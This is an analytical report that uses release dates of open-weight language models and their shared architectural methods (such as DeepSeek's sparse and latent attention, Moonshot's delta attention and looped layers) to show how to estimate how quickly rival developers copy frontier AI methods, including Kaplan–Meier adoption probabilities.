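# Using adoption lags between open AI developers to forecast how soon frontier methods are copied

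## What is being forecast: adoption, replication, catching up and lead

An adoption lag, in the development of AI language models, is the time from the first publication of a method to the release of another developer's model that uses it. Developers often copy one another's methods, and many leave dated records when they do, so a forecaster can use past lags to estimate how soon rivals will copy the next method. The estimate is less reliable when the past cases differ from the new one. They often differ, because the well-dated cases come from developers who publish their work, while the forecasts people most want concern methods that a company has kept to itself.

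A language model is a program that produces text. Its abilities depend mostly on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that its developer sets by training the model on very large amounts of text and then on narrower tasks. A method is one design or training choice that others can copy without copying the model it first appeared in, such as a way of wiring the network so that it needs less memory or a way of rewarding correct answers during training.

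An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the owner's service, as they do with ChatGPT or Claude. The research institute Epoch AI makes the same distinction on its page *Open-weight models*, based on whether the core parameters are public. Licences for open-weight models vary. Epoch AI's table of models marks Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as "unrestricted" and Google's Gemma 4 as "restricted use", but anyone can inspect either of them. One company can release both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and two days later released GPT-5, which customers can use only through a service. An open developer is any developer that releases open-weight models, whatever else it sells.

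### What an open-weight release contains

A release consists mostly of the model's weights, along with a short configuration file, usually named config.json, and in most cases a technical report. The configuration file contains the settings needed to rebuild the network, such as the number of layers, their size, and the variant of attention (the mechanism by which the model relates each word to the others). Because weights produce gibberish in a network of the wrong design, a developer can hardly leave a design choice out of the files, even if it leaves it out of the report.

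Raschka (2026), in *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures*, observes that papers on open-weight models from industry laboratories are often less detailed than they used to be, and that he now gets much of his information from the configuration file and the reference code in transformers, a widely used Python library. According to the slides of his April 2026 talk, *Understanding LLM Architectures (From Scratch)* (2026), he reads the model's report, looks at the model's page on its hosting site, opens config.json and compares the settings with those of designs he already knows. He then writes his own version of the network, starting from the most similar one he has, and checks whether it generates coherent text. If it does not, he compares it with the reference code layer by layer until he finds the mistake.

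The procedure reveals details that no paper mentions. PyCon DE's *From Scratch to Scale*, a summary of a conference keynote, uses Google's Gemma 3 as its example. Comparing the model's configuration with a known design shows that it uses sliding window attention, in which each word attends only to nearby text. Rebuilding the network layer by layer reveals finer details, including altered formulas for normalisation (the rescaling of numbers between layers) that keep training stable.

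Outsiders can therefore put a latest possible date on a developer's first use of a method. If the design is in the uploaded files, the developer was using it by the day of the upload. The developer must have settled on the design before the training run began, weeks or months earlier, but outsiders don't know exactly when.

Some methods are also harder to detect than others. A model's configuration file shows the network's architecture but not the choice of training data, the order of the training stages or the scheme for rewarding answers. For those, outsiders rely on the developer's own account, so any list of lags will lean towards methods that appear in the files. The procedure fails altogether for closed models, as Raschka says of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Outsiders cannot tell whether a closed developer adopted a published method within a month or never used it.

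### Four quantities that people call "the lag"

The adoption lag runs from the publication of a method to the follower's release of a model that uses it, and both are public events. It includes the time the follower spends reading the paper, testing the idea, training a full model and preparing the release. A short lag may mean that the follower copied the method quickly, or that it was already working on the same idea when the paper came out.

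A replication lag is the time from the first public sign of an unpublished method to another developer's working version of it. Rivals see a result and have to work out what produced it. The start and end dates are less definite than those of an adoption lag, because the first sign may be an announcement, a demonstration or a surprising test score, and the working version may be a small experiment. The choice of start date can change the measured lag a lot. For OpenAI's reasoning model o3, Epoch AI's table gives 20 December 2024 as the publication date and 16 April 2025 as the release date of the version in the table. Dating a method new in o3 from April instead of December would shorten its replication lag by 117 days.

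The capability gap compares models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests with scored answers, regardless of the methods used to build the models. It is the time between the leader reaching a given score and the follower reaching it. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* defines the lag of open-weight models in this way. The difference between the leader's and follower's best scores at a given time is a separate measure, in points. Epoch AI uses "lagged" for both measures, reporting a gap of four months, or 8 points on its capability index.

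The horizontal distance comes in two versions. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader already had the capability that the follower has now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by yaroslavvb, gives the calculation for closed and open models as

gap = D − T,

where D is the release date of an open model with score S, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached S or more. The same page carries a warning that this is not the distance to the current frontier. Its example is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with a score of 51, which matched a closed model 3.4 months older at a time when the best closed model already stood at 60.

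The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. It is usually the gap people want to know, but nobody can measure it at the time. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML coding benchmark, explains why. The analysis measures the time between a closed model passing a given score and an open model passing the same score. For recent closed models, many of these counts are still running. Averaging only the finished counts would include only the gaps that closed quickly, and so would understate the present gap. The backward-looking gap avoids this problem because the count for an open model is complete on the day of its release.

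A lead is the time during which no rival matches a developer's best model. Nobody knows its length for certain until it ends. A lead belongs to one developer, whereas most published gaps are between closed models as a group and open models as a group. For example, three companies released Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 within four weeks of one another in early 2026, and these models score between 155.3 and 156.6 in Epoch AI's table. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from that January, scores 148.2. All three companies were well ahead of this open model, but none was much ahead of the other two.

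### One timeline, several answers

Alder and Birch are two invented companies whose best models both score 40 on a benchmark at the end of a year. On 1 January Alder releases model A1, which scores 50, and credits the gain to a new training method that it doesn't describe. Birch's researchers work out what the method must be, and on 1 April they show a small model trained with it. On 1 May Alder publishes a paper with the full method. On 1 July Birch releases B1, a full-sized model that uses the method and scores 50. On the same day Alder releases A2, which scores 60. Birch releases its next model, B2, on 1 March of the following year. It scores 62, and Alder has nothing better by then.

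| Quantity | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag | 1 May, Alder's paper | 1 July, release of B1 | 2 months |
| Replication lag | 1 January, announcement with A1 | 1 April, Birch's small working version | 3 months |
| Backward-looking gap on 1 July | 1 January, Alder reaches 50 | 1 July, Birch reaches 50 | 6 months |
| Forward-looking gap on 1 July | 1 July, Alder's best model scores 60 | 1 March, Birch passes 60 | 8 months |
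| Alder's lead | 1 January, A1 passes Birch's best model | 1 March, B2 passes Alder's best model | 14 months |

Analysts can correctly describe Birch as either two or fourteen months behind from these events. The two-month figure is less impressive than it looks, because Birch had the method working a month before the paper came out. Nobody could have calculated the eight-month or fourteen-month figure on 1 July, because both depended on a model that Birch had not yet released.

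### Base rates and reference classes

Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. The customer could study his plan, or she could ask about his last ten kitchens and learn that he finished two of them within six weeks. Two in ten is a base rate, meaning how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of similar past cases, used as the starting point of a forecast. The ten kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases from which the base rate comes. Now suppose that her house is a century old, that four of the ten kitchens were in old houses, and that he finished none of those four on time. The narrower class fits her case better and has a lower base rate, but it contains only four kitchens, so she has to use judgment to choose between the classes.

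Forecasters of AI methods have the same problem. Lags between open developers are the larger and better-documented reference class, but a frontier method, meaning one that first appears in the strongest models of its day, often comes from a closed developer that publishes neither the weights nor a full description. Whether lags between open developers predict how soon others will copy such a method depends largely on which step takes followers the longest. If followers spend most of an adoption lag training and releasing a model, secrecy adds little delay, because every follower has to do that work anyway. If working out an undisclosed method would take longer than all the other steps combined, forecasts based on published methods will be too early, because followers could learn how those methods work from a paper.

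Shrinking lags need not mean shorter leads, as the timeline of Alder and Birch shows. If Alder had held its paper back until 1 June and changed nothing else, the adoption lag would have halved to one month, but the lead would still have lasted fourteen months. If Alder had instead released a model with a score of 70 in February, both lags and both gaps would have stayed the same, but its lead would have continued past March. A follower can in principle stay six or eight months behind for years without the leader losing its lead. Faster copying shortens a lead when a lack of methods is holding the follower back. It does much less when the follower lacks computing power or data, or when the leader keeps producing new methods as fast as others copy the old ones.

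### Who acts on an assumed lead

Companies already make commitments that depend on these quantities. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, commits the company to delay a highly capable model until it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. How much a company loses by pausing depends on how soon rivals would catch up with and without the pause.

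Investors also have to estimate how long a lead will last. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, on 26 October. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, the prospectus warns that differentiation among advanced models "may narrow", and the company attributes more than 80% of its last quarter's revenue to models less than six months old. Because sales are so concentrated in new models, the value of the shares depends partly on how long a new model stays ahead of rivals' cheaper offerings.

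For governments, the question arises most directly with export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, argues in a policy paper on the United States and China in 2028 that these controls defend a substantial lead in computing power, but concedes that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. The delay these controls cause depends on what a follower lacks. They can keep chips from a developer that needs them, but they don't slow the spread of a published method.

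## How long open developers took to adopt each other's published methods

The time open developers take to adopt one another's published methods varies widely. The Chinese company Z.ai released a model with DeepSeek's sparse attention a little over four months after DeepSeek published the method. Moonshot took fourteen months to release a large model with multi-head latent attention, an earlier DeepSeek design. For half of the eight methods compared here, the first rival model to use the method in the most detailed public catalogue came out six to nine months after publication. These lags depend on the starting date used, and for one method a different but defensible date changes the lag from nine months to less than zero.

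The release dates come from two pages on Raschka's site. One is the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of fact sheets on language models, as it stood at the end of November 2026, and the other is a table called *Percent Active Parameters per Token*. Most counts start on the date of the method's paper or technical report, but the count for Muon starts with a blog post and the count for index sharing starts with a model release. The gallery can miss small or obscure adopters because Raschka selects the entries himself. He began it in 2026 with 45 entries, largely models he had already written about, as he explains in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*.

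His dates can also be off by a day or two. He dates GLM-5, from Z.ai, to 11 February 2026 in the gallery and to 12 February in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis found that Z.ai created the online folder for the weights on the 11th, which supports the gallery's date. A one-day error hardly matters for a lag of several months, but some of the lags below are only days long.

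### The eight methods

Four of the methods make attention more efficient. A model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token (a word or piece of a word) it has read, and for long texts this takes a lot of memory. DeepSeek introduced **multi-head latent attention (MLA)** with its DeepSeek-V2 model in May 2024. MLA compresses the keys and values before storing them and expands them for use, which requires one extra matrix multiplication. The usual alternative, grouped-query attention, saves memory by having several attention heads share keys and values. In DeepSeek's own comparison, as Raschka reports in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (2025), MLA did better than standard attention and grouped-query attention did worse.

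**DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA)**, which DeepSeek published with an experimental model on 29 September 2025, also reduces computation. A small scoring component, the indexer, selects the earlier tokens that matter most, up to 2,048 in most of the models below, and the model attends only to those. **Index sharing** reduces computation further. In GLM-5.2, from June 2026, Z.ai runs the full indexer in one layer and reuses its selection in the next three.

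Moonshot published **Kimi Delta Attention (KDA)** with a fairly small model, Kimi Linear, on 30 October 2025. In most layers, KDA replaces the growing store of keys and values with a fixed-size memory that the model partly overwrites at each token. This memory is worse at retrieving exact details from earlier in the text, so Kimi Linear keeps one MLA layer for every three KDA layers. KDA refines an older design, Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba's Qwen3-Next had used seven weeks earlier.

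In an ordinary network, every layer adds its output to a single running stream of numbers. In 2024, researchers at ByteDance proposed hyper-connections, which split that stream into several and let the network learn how to mix them. DeepSeek published its version, **manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC)**, on 31 December 2025. It restricts the mixing so that signals neither grow nor fade over many layers.

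The other wiring change applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks, or experts, and send each token to only a few of them. NVIDIA's **latent mixture-of-experts** shrinks the list of numbers representing a token before the experts process it and enlarges the result afterwards, so the model can use more experts with the same amount of computation. In Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, for example, each token goes to 22 of 512 experts, which work at a quarter of the network's full width. NVIDIA described the idea in its December 2025 white paper on the Nemotron 3 models and released its first model that used it, Nemotron 3 Super, in March 2026.

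The last two are training methods. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The common one, AdamW, scales each parameter's change separately. **Muon**, which Keller Jordan and collaborators published in December 2024, updates a whole table of parameters together and evens out the update so that a few strong directions do not dominate it. **Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** comes from DeepSeek's February 2024 paper on models for mathematics. The model writes several answers to one question, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average, so the developer doesn't need to train a second model to estimate the expected score.

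### The adoption events

Each row below shows a developer's first model in the gallery to use another developer's method. Lags are in months, calculated as days divided by 30.44, the average length of a month.

| Method and first publication | Adopting model | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLA, DeepSeek, 7 May 2024 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 10 July 2025 | 14.1 |
| MLA | Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 2 Dec 2025 | 18.9 |
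| MLA | LongCat-Flash-Lite (Meituan) | 28 Jan 2026 | 20.7 |
| MLA | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 11 Feb 2026 | 21.2 |
| MLA | Ling 2.5 (Ant Group) | 15 Feb 2026 | 21.3 |
| DSA, DeepSeek, 29 Sept 2025 | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 11 Feb 2026 | 4.4 |
| DSA | Hy4-preview (Tencent) | 28 Aug 2026 | 10.9 |
| DSA | Naive-N0.5-Flash | 27 Sept 2026 | 11.9 |
| DSA | Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | 29 Oct 2026 | 13.0 |
| DSA | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 Nov 2026 | 13.2 |
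| DSA | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base (Baidu) | 5 Nov 2026 | 13.2 |
| DSA | GigaChat 4 (Sber) | 26 Nov 2026 | 13.9 |
| KDA, Moonshot, 30 Oct 2025 | Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 22 July 2026 | 8.7 |
| KDA | Ling 3.0 Flash (Ant Group) | 4 Aug 2026 | 9.1 |
| KDA | GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 26 Aug 2026 | 9.9 |
| KDA | AliceAI-Foundation 80B | 21 Sept 2026 | 10.7 |
| mHC, DeepSeek, 31 Dec 2025 | Motif 3 Beta, modified form (Motif) | 21 July 2026 | 6.6 |
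| mHC | GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 26 Aug 2026 | 7.8 |
| mHC | Hy4-preview, a variant (Tencent) | 28 Aug 2026 | 7.9 |
| mHC | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base (Baidu) | 5 Nov 2026 | 10.2 |
| Latent experts, NVIDIA, 15 Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 27 July 2026 | 7.4 |
| Latent experts | Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 15 Oct 2026 | 10.0 |
| Latent experts | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base (Baidu) | 5 Nov 2026 | 10.7 |
| Index sharing, Z.ai, 17 June 2026 | Hy4-preview (Tencent) | 28 Aug 2026 | 2.4 |
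| Index sharing | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) | 10 Sept 2026 | 2.8 |
| Index sharing | Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | 29 Oct 2026 | 4.4 |
| Index sharing | LongCat-2.5 (Meituan) | 2 Nov 2026 | 4.5 |
| Muon, Jordan, 8 Dec 2024 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 10 July 2025 | 7.0 |
| GRPO, DeepSeek, 5 Feb 2024 | Antares 1B (Cisco) | 21 July 2026 | 29.5 |

The list for MLA stops after five adopters, although others followed. *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, a count on Raschka's site in early September 2026, lists 24 of 101 models as using MLA or a close relative. He counts every model, and most developers release several, so the 24 come from only nine developers, including DeepSeek.

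The 29.5-month figure for GRPO clearly overstates how long the method took to spread. Configuration files don't show whether a model was trained with GRPO, and Raschka mentions it on only one fact sheet, for a small Cisco model that finds security flaws. Alibaba had used GRPO for its Qwen2.5-Math models by September 2024, seven months after DeepSeek's paper.

The table also overstates Muon's lag. Raschka believes that Kimi K2 was the first production model of its size to use a form of Muon in place of AdamW, and notes that earlier work had shown it only up to 16 billion parameters. The 16-billion-parameter model was Moonlight, which Moonshot itself released in February 2025, less than three months after Jordan published Muon. Moonlight also copied DeepSeek V3's architecture, including MLA, so Moonshot's lag for MLA falls from fourteen months to under ten if small models count. The table's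 lags are therefore upper limits, since the catalogue may be missing earlier adopters.

Developers often adopt several methods in one release, and the lags can differ widely. Z.ai's GLM-5 adopted MLA with a lag of 21 months and DSA with a lag of 4 months. The company's previous flagship, GLM-4.7, came out in December 2025 with grouped-query attention. In GLM-5, Z.ai changed the attention and increased the total size from 355 to 744 billion parameters. Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base has lags of 10 to 13 months for three methods, and it also uses a heavily compressed form of attention that DeepSeek had shipped only six months before.

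This suggests that the lag depends a good deal on when the follower next designs a model. The lag can be short if a paper appears just before a developer fixes its next design, but a method published just after that has to wait for another generation. The rows are also not independent, because the 29 adoption events come from 21 models by 15 developers, and one unusually late release lengthens several lags at once.

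Newer methods in the table seem to spread faster, with lags falling from fourteen months for MLA to about two for index sharing. Much of that is unavoidable, since a method published in June 2026 cannot have a lag of more than five months by November. It is fairer to compare methods over the same length of time. By the fifth month after publication, four other developers had adopted index sharing, and one had adopted DSA. Index sharing did spread faster, but it is a small addition for a developer that already uses DSA or something like it, while DSA changes how every attention layer works.

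### Which day starts the count

The measured adoption lag for Kimi Delta Attention depends heavily on the starting date. The first four other developers to adopt it did so 8.7 to 10.7 months after Moonshot released its paper and small model in October 2025. Moonshot released its first large model with the method, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, on 27 July 2026. Upstage adopted the method 5 days before that release, Ant Group 8 days after it, Z.ai 30 days after and AliceAI 56 days after.

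Ant Group released its 124-billion-parameter model eight days after Kimi K3, which is too little time to design and train one, so K3 cannot have prompted it to adopt KDA. Upstage released its model before K3 came out. Both must have worked from the earlier publication or from Gated DeltaNet, so the nine-month figure describes their adoption better. Counting from K3 would lead a forecaster to think that rivals copy a frontier method within days, when they had known about it for most of a year.

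Moonshot, which invented KDA, took 270 days to go from its paper to its own flagship model. Upstage, a South Korean rival that had to learn the method from the paper, took 265. If understanding the method had been the slow step, Moonshot should have been well ahead. In this case the time seems to have gone into testing the method at larger sizes and training a full model. However, Moonshot's model was more than ten times the size of Upstage's, and larger models take longer to prepare.

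The evidence from other methods is less clear. DeepSeek used mHC in its own V4 models less than four months after the paper came out, and nearly three months before any outside developer adopted it. The table below shows the same choice of starting day for five first adoptions.

| First adoption | From first publication | From a later model by the originator |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 adopts MLA | 14.1 months | 6.4 months (DeepSeek V3, 26 Dec 2024) |
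| GLM-5 adopts DSA | 4.4 months | 2.4 months (DeepSeek V3.2, 1 Dec 2025) |
| Solar Open 2 adopts KDA | 8.7 months | −5 days (Kimi K3, 27 July 2026) |
| Motif 3 Beta adopts mHC | 6.6 months | 2.9 months (DeepSeek V4, 24 April 2026) |
| Kimi K3 adopts latent experts | 7.4 months | 4.5 months (Nemotron 3 Super, 11 March 2026) |

Sometimes it makes more sense to count the lag from the later date. Kimi K2 is, in Raschka's description, basically the DeepSeek V3 architecture with more experts and fewer attention heads. Moonshot adopted the whole design, including MLA, so it was arguably responding to the release of V3 in December 2024. An earlier date can also be justified. Motif's lag for mHC would be almost 22 months if counted from ByteDance's hyper-connections paper of September 2024, although Motif modified DeepSeek's version.

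The lag for index sharing is 2.4 months, the shortest in the table. It is counted from a model release, the first clear sign of the method in the gallery, so any earlier published description would lengthen it. Z.ai calls its version IndexShare and Tencent calls its own IndexCache, so Tencent may not have taken the idea from GLM-5.2.

First publication is a good default starting event because it is the earliest day an outsider could have started copying, and it can't produce a negative lag unless two developers had the same idea independently. But early publications often concern small models, and rivals may reasonably wait until someone shows that the method works in a large one. A forecaster should choose the starting event that matches the forecast. The middle column of the table above applies when a company has just published a paper on a small experiment, and the last column, where the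 lags are much shorter, applies when a company has just released a flagship model with a method it described months ago.

### Adopting a design that its inventor had dropped

On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek released its V4 models, which use a newer attention design, compressed sparse attention, instead of DSA. DeepSeek had published DSA just under seven months earlier, and Z.ai was the only other developer in the gallery to ship it in that time. The other six adopters in the table released their first DSA models after V4, four of them in late October or November.

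A developer that adopts a method late is not necessarily thirteen months behind, because DSA may suit some of its models better than the newer design does. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further and converting its 24 MLA layers to DSA, and it could hardly have changed the whole architecture that way. Such a retrofit can make adoption quick once the developer decides on it, however old the method is. Naive-N0.5-Flash, which is not a Xiaomi release, was made similarly from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 by replacing its full-attention layers with DSA. Xiaomi's own MiMo-V2.6 models, released six days earlier, still have full-attention layers.

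An adoption lag is a poor measure of how far behind the follower is. Mistral took thirteen months to adopt DeepSeek's DSA but four to adopt Z.ai's index sharing, in the same model. An observer would have placed Mistral a year behind DeepSeek from the first lag alone, or nearly level with Z.ai from the second.

Deciding what counts as DSA also takes some judgment. MiniMax (June 2026), Alibaba (August), StepFun (September) and Meituan (November) each released their own sparse attention instead of using DeepSeek's. Meituan's version selects the 2,048 most relevant tokens, as DSA usually does. Counting these four as adopters would raise the number of followers from seven to eleven but would not change the first-adopter lag, since Z.ai adopted DSA before any of them released their versions.

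### Looped models: a common source or a common idea?

Between July and November 2026 four developers released models that run some of their layers more than once. An ordinary model passes each token through every layer a single time. A looped model sends the output of a block of layers back through the same block, which adds computation without adding parameters. Raschka counts the total as

layer applications = layers before the loop + (layers in the loop × passes) + layers after the loop.

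| Model | Released | Layer applications |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige 4.2 3B (Nanbeige) | 21 July 2026 | 22 × 2 = 44 |
| Dory1.0 4B (NVIDIA) | 16 October 2026 | 8 + 20 × 2 + 8 = 56 |
| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines Lab) | 20 November 2026 | 6 + 12 × 3 + 6 = 48 |
| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | 23 November 2026 | 26 + 28 × 2 + 24 = 106 |

The lag depends on whom these developers copied, and there are several candidates. The idea goes back to a 2018 paper on Universal Transformers. ByteDance revived it in October 2025 with Ouro, a set of small models that pass each token through the whole network up to four times. Counted from Ouro, the lags are about nine months for Nanbeige and about a year or a little more for the others, close to the lags for KDA and DSA.

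The three later models may have taken the method from Nanbeige 4.2, in which case their lags are 87, 122 and 125 days from its release. But Nanbeige repeats its entire stack of layers, while all three later models repeat only the middle. Nanbeige's developers also found that a third pass brought little benefit for the extra computation, yet Thinking Machines Lab chose three passes. If the later developers were copying Nanbeige, they copied only the general idea of repeating layers.

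Press reports, including one in The Information, claimed that OpenAI's closed model Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Raschka wrote that people were making too much of this. He noted that he had described Nanbeige's loop about two months earlier, called looping "just a tiny architectural tweak", and thought the journalist might have misunderstood the method or been referring to something else. Outsiders can't inspect Astra to check. The reports came too late to have influenced Nanbeige's use of looping, but they may have encouraged the three releases of October and November.

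Looping is also quick to try. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated a block of middle layers in finished models without further training. Simply repeating the block usually made the models worse, and they had to find a better way to apply the loop. Still, a developer with a finished model can run that experiment in days. GLM-5.4 has 78 distinct layers, as GLM-5 did, and about the same number of parameters, so Z.ai may have added the loop to a design it already had.

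A common cause seems more likely than a chain of copying. By mid-2026 every developer had access to the same papers and the same reason to want more computation out of a given number of parameters. The four designs also differ in which layers they repeat, how often, and how they feed the first pass into the next. I would record them as a cluster of similar releases with no established source, rather than as four adoption lags. The lag for GLM-5.4 is four months, thirteen months or eight years depending on the assumed source, so a forecaster's choice of source would mostly determine the answer.

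### Copying the code is the quick part

Developers usually credit their sources when they borrow a component, which makes most of the other cases easier to trace. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, read the credits in seven technical reports and found that each named the origin of the borrowed parts he checked. He also examined how much code new models share in transformers, the library of reference code, by comparing three core blocks of each architecture (attention, the feed-forward network, and the decoder layer that combines them). Of the 48 architectures that the library added in 2025, 39 took at least two of these blocks from another model.

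| Year added | Architectures taking two or more core blocks from another model |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 of 12 |
| 2023 | 2 of 15 |
| 2024 | 17 of 30 |
| 2025 | 39 of 48 |
| 2026, to 13 November | 38 of 43 |

Türkoğlu warns against reading this rise as a sudden boom in copying. Around 2024 the library's maintainers began to write new models as edits of older ones, so some of the rise reflects their habits rather than the developers' choices, and he says his data cannot separate the two. Most of the borrowed blocks came from Meta's Llama (80), followed by DeepSeek-V3 (13), but these counts also measure shared code, not influence on design.

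The study is more informative about how small the differences in code can be. In the library, Qwen3's attention differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, apart from an optional feature that is off by default. MLA and DSA take more work, but once a developer has published a method and someone has added it to a shared library, writing the code can account for very little of a seven- or nine-month lag.

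Testing whether the method helps probably takes longer, and published reports often don't settle the question. In a random sample of 40 reports, Türkoğlu found that 28 made a total of 73 claims about new architectural or training ideas. Only 19 of those claims came with a controlled comparison, meaning runs with and without the new part that used the same model size, data and amount of training. Another 20 came with a comparison that changed other things too, and 34 came with none. Türkoğlu notes that an untested claim can still be true. However, when earlier work tested many proposed changes in one shared setup, most did not improve performance.

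His counts need some caution. Two language models read and coded the reports, a third settled their disagreements, and a script checked that the quotations existed, but no human had checked the coding. The sample also leaves out the 80 architectures in the library that don't link to a paper, which are presumably the worst documented. Fixing either problem would probably not raise 19 out of 73 to a majority.

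A follower who reads about a method therefore often has to test it from scratch. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, describe one procedure for this, modelled on industry practice. They train small models with and without the change at five budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and fit a curve to the prediction error, or loss, of each version:

L(C) = L∞ + α·C^(−γ),

where C is the computation spent on training, L∞ is the error that no amount of computation removes, and α and γ describe how fast the rest shrinks. If the curve for the new version lies below the old one, the change should also help at larger sizes. They then train models of a billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens to see whether the gain lasts. Even the largest of these tests is tiny next to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so a developer would want to repeat them at several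 larger sizes before committing a full training run.

Most of this testing stays private. Wang and colleagues note that developers rarely report publicly which ideas they abandoned or why, and the record of adoptions omits this too. MiniMax is a partial exception because its decision is visible in its models. It used Lightning Attention, which takes less compute, in MiniMax-M1, then went back to full attention for M2. Raschka thinks the reason was likely to improve performance. MiniMax then introduced its own sparse attention with M3. The table of adoption events includes only methods that at least one rival shipped, so it omits the many papers whose methods nobody adopted. A forecaster who uses its lags for a new method assumes that rivals will eventually adopt that method.

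## Turning a list of lags into a probability

A forecaster cannot use a table of adoption lags alone to calculate how likely a developer is to adopt a new method within a given time, because the table lists only the developers that adopted. The probability also has to account for those that have not. The seven rows for DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) average 11.5 months, but that average leaves out seven of the twelve developers on the list used below, which had not copied it after almost fourteen months.

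Project planners also start from reference classes, as the customer did with her builder's ten kitchens, and call the method reference class forecasting. The method is based on work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who called this taking an "outside view", according to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017). *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) presented its first practical use, on the costs of large transport projects.

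There is some evidence that using comparison classes helps. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied forecasting tournaments run by an American intelligence research agency, and his advice, reprinted in *ten commandments for aspiring superforecasters*, includes looking for comparison classes even for events that seem unique. AI Impacts, a research group, describes how trained forecasters in his project recorded which parts of their training they used for each prediction, and using comparison classes was associated with greater accuracy. This is only a correlation, and better forecasters may have been more likely to use comparison classes.

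### Who counts, and from when

The panel has twelve developers: Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi, Mistral, Moonshot, Baidu, Alibaba, MiniMax, Ant Group, StepFun, Meta and NVIDIA. Each released a model in 2026 that appears in Raschka's gallery. DeepSeek is excluded because it invented the method. The Russian company Sber adopted DSA but is not on the panel, so its adoption doesn't count. Adding Sber without also adding similar companies that did not adopt DSA would push the estimate up.

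The count starts on 29 September 2025, when DeepSeek published DSA, and stops 13.9 months later, on 26 November 2026, the date of the gallery snapshot. Five of the twelve adopted DSA in that time. For the other seven, the forecaster knows only that the lag is longer than 13.9 months.

Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a study ends. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that such a patient's survival time is censored, meaning that the recorded time underestimates the true one, which nobody knows yet. Dropping these patients would make the disease look deadlier than it is, just as dropping the developers that haven't adopted a method makes copying look faster than it is.

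The standard way to use unfinished cases is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Let S(t) be the share of developers that have not adopted by time t. It starts at 1 and changes only when somebody adopts:

S(tⱼ) = S(tⱼ₋₁) × (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ),

where tⱼ is the time of the j-th adoption, dⱼ is the number of developers that adopt at that moment, and nⱼ is the number still under observation that had not adopted just before it. The probability of adoption by time t is 1 − S(t).

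For DSA, Z.ai's adoption after 4.4 months lowers S from 1 to 11/12. Tencent's adoption after 10.9 months multiplies S by 10/11, giving 10/12. Mistral, Moonshot and Baidu follow between 13.0 and 13.2 months and bring S down to 7/12, or 58%. The chance of having adopted is 1 − S, so a developer on the panel had an 8% chance of adopting within six months, 17% within twelve and 42% within 13.9.

The curve can also give a probability for a developer that has already gone some time without adopting. If a developer has not adopted by month 6, its chance of adopting by month 13.9 is 1 − S(13.9)/S(6) = 1 − (7/12)/(11/12), or about 36%.

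### The first adopter and the typical adopter

The first-adopter lag for DSA is 4.4 months. The typical-adopter lag, the time it takes half the panel to adopt, is more than 13.9 months, at least three times as long. How much longer depends on whether Naive-N0.5-Flash, the Xiaomi derivative, and the in-house sparse attention of MiniMax, Alibaba and StepFun count as adoption.

| What counts as adopting DSA | Adopters, out of 12 | First adopter | Half the panel |
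|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own release uses DSA | 5 | 4.4 months | Not within 13.9 months |
| Also the model derived from Xiaomi's | 6 | 4.4 months | 13.2 months |
| Own release uses DSA or a home-made variant | 8 | 4.4 months | 13.0 months |
| All of the above | 9 | 4.4 months | 11.9 months |

The first-adopter lag is the same in every row, and the typical-adopter lag is always at least about three times as long. The share of adopters varies much more, from 42% to 75%. A forecaster should therefore define adoption before making the forecast, since a loose question such as "will rivals copy it?" could resolve either way.

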